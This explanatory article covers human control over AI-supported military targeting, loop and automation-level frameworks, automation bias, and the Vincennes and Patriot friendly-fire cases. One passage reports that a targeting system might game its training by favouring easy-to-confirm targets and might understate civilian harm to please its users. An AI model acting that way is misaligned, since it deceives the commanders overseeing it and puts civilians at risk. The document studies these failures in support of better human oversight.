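# Human control and decision loops in AI-supported weapons and targeting systems

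## How people and machines share a decision to use force

Armed forces use software to search intelligence for possible targets, rank them, propose ways of attacking them and, in some weapons, complete the attack. People set the aims, approve or refuse particular strikes, supervise systems that run by themselves, or set limits in advance and then let the system operate. In this field, human control means the part of a decision to use force that people still make, and how well placed they are to make it. Engineers and lawyers call the process a "decision loop", and much of the public argument has been about whether a person remains in it.

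Militaries have used computers in decisions to use force for decades, above all in air defence. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe the older programs as rule-based, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, as when a program works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how they get from input to output. These systems appeal to armies because phones, cameras and satellites now produce far more material than analysts can read. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that words such as "support" and "assist" assume that the software helps the person using it, which has to be checked case by case.

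### One target, from aim to assessment

Military staffs call the work of choosing what to attack "targeting" and organise it as a cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for the US armed forces, divides the cycle into six phases. In practice the phases overlap and staffs revisit them, but a single target can be followed through them in order. In an invented example, two neighbouring states are at war, and one suspects that a vehicle workshop on the edge of a small town across the border repairs the enemy's rocket launchers.

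The cycle begins with a commander's objectives and guidance. In this example, the commander wants to stop rocket fire on border villages, gives high priority to launchers and the places that service them, and forbids any strike near the town's hospital without approval from a higher headquarters. Software does little at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun's study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), describes its use at this point as more an aspiration than a reality, though computer war games may indirectly shape a commander's plans.

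The machine does most of its work in the next phase, target development. One program compares satellite images and flags lorries that now arrive at the workshop at night. Another links phones inside the building to numbers that enemy soldiers have called. A facilities database, last updated four years ago, lists the site as an army depot. The system merges this information and places the workshop ninth on a list of sixty, with a confidence score of 87%. The step at which a person or a system proposes something as a target is called target nomination.

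An analyst must then vet the proposal by checking whether the intelligence behind it is accurate and current. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* sets five basic headings for this work: identification, location, function, significance and description. The workshop's function is hard to classify because a bus company has rented half of the building since the database entry was made. NATO calls a place with both military and civilian functions "dual-use" and requires commanders to judge, on the information they have, whether it is a lawful military objective and, if so, whether the expected civilian harm would be disproportionate. The workshop remains a candidate until someone validates it. Calling it a "target" does not establish that attacking it would be lawful, and NATO states that a legal assessment must still come before any attack.

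The third phase is capabilities analysis. Software can pair available aircraft with bombs, model the blast and produce a collateral damage estimate, which approximates the unintended deaths and destruction the strike might cause. People still have to supply or question the assumptions, such as how many mechanics sleep in the building and when the buses leave. In the fourth phase, a human commander decides whether to approve the strike and, if so, assigns a unit to carry it out. Software may have prepared everything the commander reads.

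The fifth phase is planning and carrying out the mission. A program can watch the workshop and alert the staff to changes, and a guidance system can steer the bomb. The crew or their controllers look for signs that the situation no longer matches the plan, such as passengers waiting outside, and can call off the strike. Afterwards, in combat assessment, software compares images from before and after the strike, while analysts judge whether the repairs have stopped and who died. A mistake in this assessment can enter the database as fact and influence the next round of targeting.

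The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which planners have time. When a launcher appears unexpectedly, staffs switch to dynamic targeting, which deals with opportunities in the current operating period, usually 24 hours. It shortens the work to finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. "Engaging" means using a weapon against a particular target.

Two invented scenarios illustrate how differently a hurried decision can go. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets with sources, confidence levels and collateral damage estimates. The chosen target prepares to move, so the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system offers one, flags its munition's larger blast radius and updates the damage estimate. The officers and their lawyer then weigh the extra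 risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, the analyst has three minutes. The system has given a man a score of seven out of ten, the threshold for treating him as an enemy fighter. The duty translator is away, so the analyst relies on a machine translation of the man's text message, reads some of the evidence, skips the rest and confirms the target. Neither scenario is evidence of how often such cases occur. The tools are much alike and a person approves the target in both, so the difference is how much time that person has and how much of the output anyone can check.

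### Advisers and autonomous weapons

The software in the workshop example is an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to use force to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The same commander could have used a drone that circled over the district with a stored profile of a rocket launcher and dived at whatever matched it. People would still have chosen the type of target, the area and the hours, but a sensor reading after launch would have determined which vehicle was attacked, and on which street. Autonomous weapons need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines.

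Blanchard and Bruun explain how this difference affects the consequences of mistakes. If an autonomous weapon matches a delivery van to the launcher profile, the attack follows unless something interrupts it. If an advisory system makes the same false match, nobody is harmed until a person accepts the output and acts on it. The safeguards for the weapon are therefore limits on place, duration and target type, and a means of shutting it down, while the advisory system relies on the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard its output. Whoever launches the drone also has to judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful, even though a street that was empty at launch may be full an hour later.

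In practice, whether a system advises or acts autonomously depends on how people use it. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Someone has to switch the Patriot from one mode to the other, but the same change can also happen gradually, without a switch. Blanchard and Bruun argue that an advisory system becomes a "de facto" autonomous weapon when operators passively approve whatever it recommends.

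Human approval could become a formality without anyone intending it. Suppose a system sends one officer 300 target nominations in a ten-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each, without a break. If one nomination in ten is wrong, the officer reviews thirty bad targets that day, and can't tell which they are from the system's own summary alone. If the officer approves the nominations anyway, the results will be close to what they would have been without human approval. A high approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened, since a very accurate system would also produce one. One way to test whether the officer would catch errors is to insert known false targets into the queue and count how many the officer rejects.

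How the software is connected to the weapon also matters. Blanchard and Bruun point to experimental programmes that link decision-support software directly to fire control, so that it cues the weapon for the operator and fewer steps separate a bad output from a shot. The classification also affects which rules apply. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, observes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes systems that are not themselves weapons. The directive would therefore not cover a program that nominates the workshop as a target, even though the program did more than any bomb to put the workshop in danger.

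### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for all this comes from control engineering. DiNapoli finds it in a 1965 review for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation, gave weapons a threefold version in 2012:

- A person is *in the loop* if an attack goes ahead only with that person's approval.
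- A person is *on the loop* if the system proceeds unless that person stops it.
- People are *out of the loop* if nobody can approve or stop the individual attack once the system is active.

A commander who approves the bombing of a workshop is in the loop. A supervisor who watches a drone's video, ready to abort the attack, is on the loop. If the drone flies beyond radio contact, the supervisor can no longer intervene and everyone is out of the loop.

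These labels describe where a person sits in the process but not what that person knows or could change, which is one reason DiNapoli would drop them. Which label applies also depends on where the loop is drawn. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Likewise, the commander was in the loop for the strike, but perhaps nobody was in the loop when the software ranked the workshop ninth and another building sixty-first, too low for anyone ever to look at it.

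A more serious problem is that the labels set no minimum standard. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, counts as a human in the loop. DiNapoli's military example is the Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, a US Army gun that shoots down incoming shells. An operator authorises fire, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as close to the limit of human reaction. Some critics would call that operator out of the loop. The arrangement may well be sensible for a gun aimed at falling shells, but the same label also covers an operator who studies a target folder for an hour before authorising force.

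People in the loop can also lose control because of an earlier design fault. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Steering control had passed from one station to another, and the crew, confused about which station had it, turned the ship into the tanker's path while trying to get it back.

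DiNapoli wants to replace the loop labels with "meaningful human control" as the standard, but states and campaigners still dispute what that phrase means. The labels remain useful because they indicate whether anyone can still stop an attack, which a person out of the loop cannot do, however well informed.

### Grading the automation

Engineers have a more detailed scale, with ten levels of automation, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out in 1978 while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person automatically (7), only on request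 (8), or only when its own program selects the event for reporting (9). At level 10 it acts without reference to people. In-the-loop systems go no higher than level 5, and level 6 is the classic case of a person on the loop.

A single number still hides a great deal, because a system can do nearly all of one job and almost none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into information gathering, analysis, decision and action, each with its own grade from low to high. Applied to the workshop and to the circling drone, the scheme gives roughly this:

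| Function | Planned strike on the workshop | Drone with a launcher profile |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | High: programs collect images and phone data continuously | High: the drone's own sensors supply the data |
| Analysis | High: software merges the data, scores the site and ranks it | High: software compares each object with the profile |
| Decision | Low to middling: software proposes, a commander chooses | High: a match is enough |
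| Action | Low to middling: a crew releases the bomb, guidance steers it | High: the drone attacks by itself |

The two systems differ in the lower half of the table but are nearly the same in the upper half. Arguments about the loop usually concern the decision row. But the four-year-old depot record entered the workshop's file during information gathering, and analysis produced the score of 87%, both before the commander had anything to decide. A low grade for decision offers little protection if the person deciding has only the results of those two earlier stages to rely on.

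Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who used to read reports and form a view now checks a score that the system has already produced. This takes a different skill and isn't obviously easier.

### What each side must know about the other

Such auditing can go wrong through what psychologists call automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It takes two forms. The person may follow wrong advice, as when the officer approves the workshop because of the 87%, although a bus timetable is in the same folder. Or they may miss something the machine did not flag, such as a launcher in a barn two streets away. The second form is harder to catch because no mistaken recommendation appears on the screen for a colleague to question.

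Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's correct output in favour of their own judgement. An officer who was embarrassed by the system last week might dismiss its accurate warning that people are asleep in the workshop. Telling operators to be more sceptical therefore won't always help. Armies need calibrated trust, which means relying on the system according to how reliable it is in the situation at hand. If the system is right 95% of the time about vehicles in open desert and 60% of the time about vehicles among houses, an officer who treats every output as 80% reliable trusts it too little in the desert and too much among houses.

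People need a mental model to adjust their trust in this way, meaning a working understanding of how the system reaches its outputs and when it fails. Researchers also use the term for the system's stored representation of its operator and the task. Both models must be roughly accurate for the division of labour to work.

The operator needs to know what data the system used, how old they are, how certain the result is and where the system tends to fail. In the workshop example, the officer needs to see that the images date from last week and the depot record from four years ago. The officer also needs to know what the score means. A score of 87% is useful if, in past tests, about 87 of every 100 nominations with that score proved correct. If nobody has run such tests in similar towns, the officer should not read the score as the probability that the nomination is correct.

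DiNapoli argues that an operator need not understand a system's code, just as a mortar crew need not understand Newtonian physics, provided that the people who built the system understand how it works. If an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and its developers cannot explain how it arrives at its list, the analyst only appears to be in control, however carefully the request is worded. DiNapoli accepts that thorough testing can supply much of the missing understanding even when the inner workings remain obscure. This is reasonable up to a point, but Blanchard and Bruun list as a known weakness of AI its tendency to fail in settings unlike those it was designed for, and an enemy has every reason to create such settings.

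The other half of the requirement, which gets less attention, is that the system must represent the operator's aims, rules and limits in a form that affects what it does. The commander wanted less rocket fire on the villages, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a system might instead learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter, because its training rewarded confirmation. It might also understate civilian harm because its users prefer to hear that harm is low. The two writers say researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced AI models. This makes the failures plausible in targeting software but does not show how common they are there. Simpler software can also fail to follow the operator's limits. The rule about the hospital has to be in the software as a boundary around the hospital's correct location, and a drone that took off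 at eleven has to receive notice of a ceasefire that starts at noon.

A gap in the system's data can hide a gap in how its ranking reflects the commander's priorities, and vice versa. If the database doesn't include the bus company's lease and the ranking doesn't account for the commander's concern for civilian traffic, the officer on shift sees a tidy entry with a high score and has two minutes to deal with it, with no visible reason to refuse.

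## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. The system's data tapes survived, so investigators could compare what it had measured with what the crew remembered seeing and saying.

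Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report, contains his findings and the review comments of General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty served on Crist's staff and recommended that nobody be disciplined, so his opinions about blame deserve more caution than the tape data, which technical staff at a naval laboratory extracted.

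### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, both sides were attacking merchant ships, and the US Navy was escorting tankers. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate *Stark* by mistake the year before. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. That morning the cruiser *Vincennes* and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats, and the *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters during the fight.

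Flight 655 took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. Aegis detected it at 47 nautical miles. Standing orders required crews to treat every aircraft leaving Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy", so an operator gave Flight 655 that designation. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable and found no match. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's delay.

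About three minutes after take-off, the sailor who supervised identification announced a military transponder code and a possible F-14. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on a large shared screen. The crew told their superiors that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the fighter turned away, and the superiors agreed, provided the crew gave a warning first. The crew broadcast repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies. Some of the warnings on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot had no reason to answer them even if he heard them. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency either.

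One officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him. Meanwhile, one of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and equipment off the consoles. Rogers held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports to the command team, began to report that it was losing height, and he was eventually shouting. Crowe estimated that Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship.

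From detection to impact took seven minutes and eight seconds. Rogers had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds when he decided to fire. The tapes and the crew's version, most of it from a message the ship sent later that day, compare as follows:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew entered or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout: 12,000 feet at 14 miles, 12,950 at launch | 7,800 feet and descending |
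| Speed | 382 knots at 14 miles, 385 at launch | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Civilian-type code 6760 only | Military code 1100, with civilian-type code 6675 |
| Identity | None: Aegis could not determine aircraft type | "Unknown, assumed enemy", then F-14 |

The airliner's transponder and the radar on the *Vincennes* both showed the aircraft climbing steadily, and crew members on the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, also saw it rising.

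### Codes, numbers and screens

A transponder answers a radio query with a code. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, while Mode II is for military aircraft. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code, but the identification supervisor also received a Mode II reply, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked with Iranian F-14s. He was using a separate indicator on which the operator sets the distance from which to accept replies, and that setting did not move with the aircraft he had selected. He selected Flight 655 as it left the runway and kept the setting at that distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The weather that day was carrying signals unusually far, so Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the Mode II reply.

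Aegis matched replies to aircraft and never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. The supervisor had therefore seen a real reply but attributed it to the wrong aircraft, and the indicator's design made that mistake easy.

The change of track number created another opportunity for confusion. Aegis gives each aircraft a number, and the *Vincennes* first used 4474 for Flight 655. The *Sides* was reporting the same aircraft as 4131 over a shared data link, so the *Vincennes*'s computers matched the two tracks and adopted 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. Soon afterwards, according to the tapes, an operator on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen that distant aircraft's altitude of 11,900 feet and speed of 448 knots.

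Fogarty found that two aircraft had never shared the number 4131 and concluded that the link had not mixed them up. That does not rule out the possibility that someone looked up the old number and mistook the result for Flight 655's data. The speed of 448 knots is close to the 445 that the crew reported, but the altitude is far from 7,800 feet, so the similar speed may be a coincidence. Investigators could not recover what Rogers or his closest advisers had called up on their consoles.

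The displays also made altitude harder to follow than necessary. The command team's four large screens, each 42 inches square, showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. An operator had to select the aircraft and read its altitude from a small display at his own console. That display did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so he had to remember the previous reading and compare. It also showed the aircraft's range, which was falling while the altitude rose. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had swapped the two figures, or had read out ranges that others took for altitudes.

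Rogers's screen was set to the gunboats, and he relied on an adviser, Lieutenant Commander Lustig, for the air picture. They worked under "command by negation", in which subordinates proceed unless the commander objects. Rogers was in the loop for the decision to fire, since only he or his tactical action officer could release weapons. His role in identifying the aircraft was closer to being on the loop. Lustig had an altitude display in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without checking it. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable.

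A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist attributed the false reports to "scenario fulfillment," in which people convinced that a particular event is under way unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. The warnings, the gunfight and the announcement of an F-14 make this plausible. But the two specialists reached Bahrain only after the hearings had closed. The internal circuit on which the coordinator spoke is also not among those the investigators list as taped, so his exact words and their timing are known only from memory.

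Those memories were poor. Several of the crew recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet when the ship fired or when the missiles struck. Fogarty traced one such recollection to a point on the tapes 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea. The error also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first described the aircraft as diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal air corridor. The aircraft was actually climbing inside the corridor.

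On the *Sides*, two of the crew read the civilian-type code and thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because he thought F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Better reading of the data was therefore only part of the difference between the *Sides* and the *Vincennes*, because the *Sides* was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

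### Too much trust or too little

Two recent works cite the accident as an example of opposite faults. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof 2026) calls automation bias a primary cause. It says that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon and that the crew deferred to the label despite contrary evidence, such as a fighter being half the size of an airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026) presents the accident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Both works are about other subjects and give the accident only a few sentences, and both credit Aegis with an identification it didn't make.

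Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The fuller release of the US Department of Defense report describes a rule that let the system automatically label an aircraft "assumed enemy", but the rule applied to objects flying above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots. Flight 655 was flying far lower and slower, and people entered both of its labels. The crew could not have noticed that the aircraft was too big to be a fighter, because the ship's radar operators had no way to tell a contact's size.

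Crootof's reading is still partly right. The supervisor trusted the reply on his indicator without making sure which aircraft had sent it, which is a fairly pure case of automation bias. The "F-14" tag then appeared on the shared screen, where it looked as reliable as the radar data beside it, and most of the crew deferred to what was a colleague's guess. Crist observed that entering the aircraft in the system as an F-14 had produced a "positive, authoritative identification".

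The best evidence for the other reading is Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from Aegis. But it's hard to find anyone on the *Vincennes* who saw that the plane was climbing and refused to believe it. Lustig didn't look, and the coordinator may have misread his display. The transponder code didn't prove the plane was civilian either, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III.

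Neither label fits the whole accident. The crew relied too much on one machine reading and too little on others, and they relied most on what they told one another. General advice to trust the computer more or less would not have helped much, because the same system held the aircraft's correct altitude and an incorrect identification. The crew needed a way to tell which items a sensor had measured and which a shipmate had typed in.

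The two reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, arguing that even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have been "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers never received the clear evidence he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. On this view, better displays could have saved the airliner only by providing that evidence. Fogarty, however, listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. If he was right, a display that plainly showed the aircraft climbing could have made a difference even though it was assumed hostile.

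### Repairs, and the comparison with learning systems

Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the transponder indicator follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested adding the words "ascending" or "descending", and wanted the most important information separated from the rest so that commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays. For training, Fogarty proposed missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, with civilian codes, close to simulated enemies, and he wanted operators to learn the pitfalls of the transponder indicator.

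Fogarty also proposed strengthening the post of the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence. The officer in that post had not finished qualifying for it. In the last two minutes he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, while a colleague asked the system more than twenty times for a radar to guide the missiles. Fogarty also wanted Lustig's position relieved of its radio duties.

Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci approved the report in August 1988 and sent it to the Navy for action. By then the task force in the Gulf had reworded its radio warnings, and Crist had promised to correct the order that treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. The report gives only the officers' recommendations on displays and training, so it does not show whether ships received new screens or crews trained differently.

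In 1988, Aegis followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. The accident therefore provides no evidence of how often a trained classifier mistakes an airliner for a fighter, or of how a crew would respond if the system itself proposed "F-14" with a confidence score. Experiments are needed to measure how common either kind of misplaced trust is, because a single case can't show this. The accident is also a poor guide to accidents in which the system supplies the wrong classification, as Patriot did in 2003.

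The problem of the typed label carries over to newer systems and may be worse in them. On the *Vincennes*, a wrong guess stayed on the screen for about four minutes. In a targeting database, an analyst's guess can stay for years, and software trained on the database may return it to a later user as a new finding. That user would have more trouble than Rogers's crew in discovering that a person had made the guess.

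## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the wrong identification came from the computer, rather than from people typing it in as on the *Vincennes*. Software in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system reported enemy missiles where there were none, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One was a British Tornado bomber, shot down over Kuwait on the night of 22 March; both crew died. The other was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down near Karbala on 2 April; its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot took a Patriot radar for a threat and fired on it.

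The Army keeps its full findings secret. Much of the public account comes from John Hawley, an Army psychologist whose *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with air-defence systems. In 2004 a general asked him to explain how the accidents had become possible, and he read the investigators' files. He had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he had an earlier judgement to defend.

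### How a battery sorts its radar tracks

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where an officer and an assistant sit at two screens. The computer classifies each object on the radar as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signal). It bases this on the object's flight profile and its response to an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). A battalion command post coordinates several batteries and should give them a wider picture of the airspace.

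In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out and ranks threats for a soldier to engage. In automatic mode, it fires unless a soldier stops it.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the Army built in the 1970s to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification is far more likely. Its automatic mode also gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement under way. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because these left too little time for a person to handle each step, and the Army came to rely on it.

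### A minute over Kuwait

The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after the aircraft had begun its descent to base on its return from Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The aircraft's descent fitted the Patriot computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile. That profile covered the many types in use around the world, and the board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They got no reply to an IFF challenge and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

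A working IFF reply would have saved the aircraft. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code common to all coalition aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes. It counted their absence as a contributing factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode. Because of the poor connection, the battery's crew also lacked the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

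An IFF reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply does not prove that it is hostile. Patriot's criteria already counted the lack of a reply as evidence of a hostile missile, so another unanswered challenge gave the crew no independent check on the computer's classification.

The Ministry of Defence reported that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. The British figure is more persuasive because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, and because the figure bears directly on the finding that waiting would have helped.

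It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The British description of a crew deciding to launch is consistent with this, but Hawley attributes both shootdowns to reliance on automatic mode. The crew were therefore either in the loop and approved the shot, or on the loop and did not stop it.

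### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. As Hawley describes it, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April a ballistic missile appeared on the battalion's screens, and the tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order removed the last barrier to firing. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

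Under the standby arrangement, a person controlled the launch, but the effect of the order was not clear. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, US Central Command's investigators found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status, but the investigators' public summary gave no details.

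Accounts differ on what the computer got wrong. Central Command concluded that two batteries had misidentified the F/A-18 as a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a track where there was no object. A Patriot missile searches for its target with its own radar as it gets close, and on his account it found the fighter instead. The question may never be settled because, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed Army sources for his account of that night.

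According to those sources, the track looked convincing. Several batteries were following it, and the computer had calculated that it came from Iraq and would hit one of them, Echo Battery. The batteries ran the same software and could all make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Pressing one button would have displayed the target's speed, which distinguishes a missile from an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked it. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen also showed White's wingman as a ballistic missile. Officers there had more time, examined the flight data despite orders to launch, and held their fire.

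In the F-16 incident, two days after the Tornado was hit, it was the pilot who made the mistaken identification. Believing that a radar had targeted the plane, the pilot fired a missile that damaged the Patriot radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents together and found that the forces' air-defence systems did not reliably exchange or match their tracks, and that a battery could be "very much alone".

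The board also pointed out how rare real targets were. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries in the field, there were potentially millions of occasions on which a radar could observe a friendly aircraft. If there were one million, and the software mistook an aircraft for a missile only once in 100,000 observations, it would have produced ten false missiles against nine real ones. A missile symbol on a crew's display would then have been slightly more likely to be false than real.

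### What the crews had learned

The Army had evidence before the war that Patriot misclassified tracks. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had revealed the fault, but developers had not fully corrected it and operator training did not cover it. Crews could therefore go on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The British board found that the Army trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice with false alarms. The Army's board criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

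The soldiers Riggs met in Kuwait before the invasion, however, knew that some of the missiles on their screens were false, but they had no reliable way to tell which. Riggs saw false tracks appear repeatedly on the battalion's screens. Once an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot, and they said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army review, nobody warned the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the tracks for practice.

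### Why supervision takes more skill

Hawley argues that crews need more training to supervise an automated system than to operate one by hand. The Army had expected them to need less. A manual operator works through each track and so understands the situation by the time a decision is needed. A supervisor has to build that understanding while the software does the work, notice the rare error and step in, sometimes within seconds. This requires knowing how the software classifies objects and where it tends to fail, as well as knowing air defence.

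*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army study, described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Operators also lose skill because the software handles the ordinary cases they used to practise on. Experienced operators get rusty, and new ones may never learn which signs distinguish one kind of object from another, because the system filters out those signs before they reach the screen. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco add in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006) that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has discovered. When trainers add a known fault to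 the exercises, crews may learn it as another routine instead of learning to expect surprises. Greater reliability can make this worse, because people check the system less often and are less prepared when it fails.

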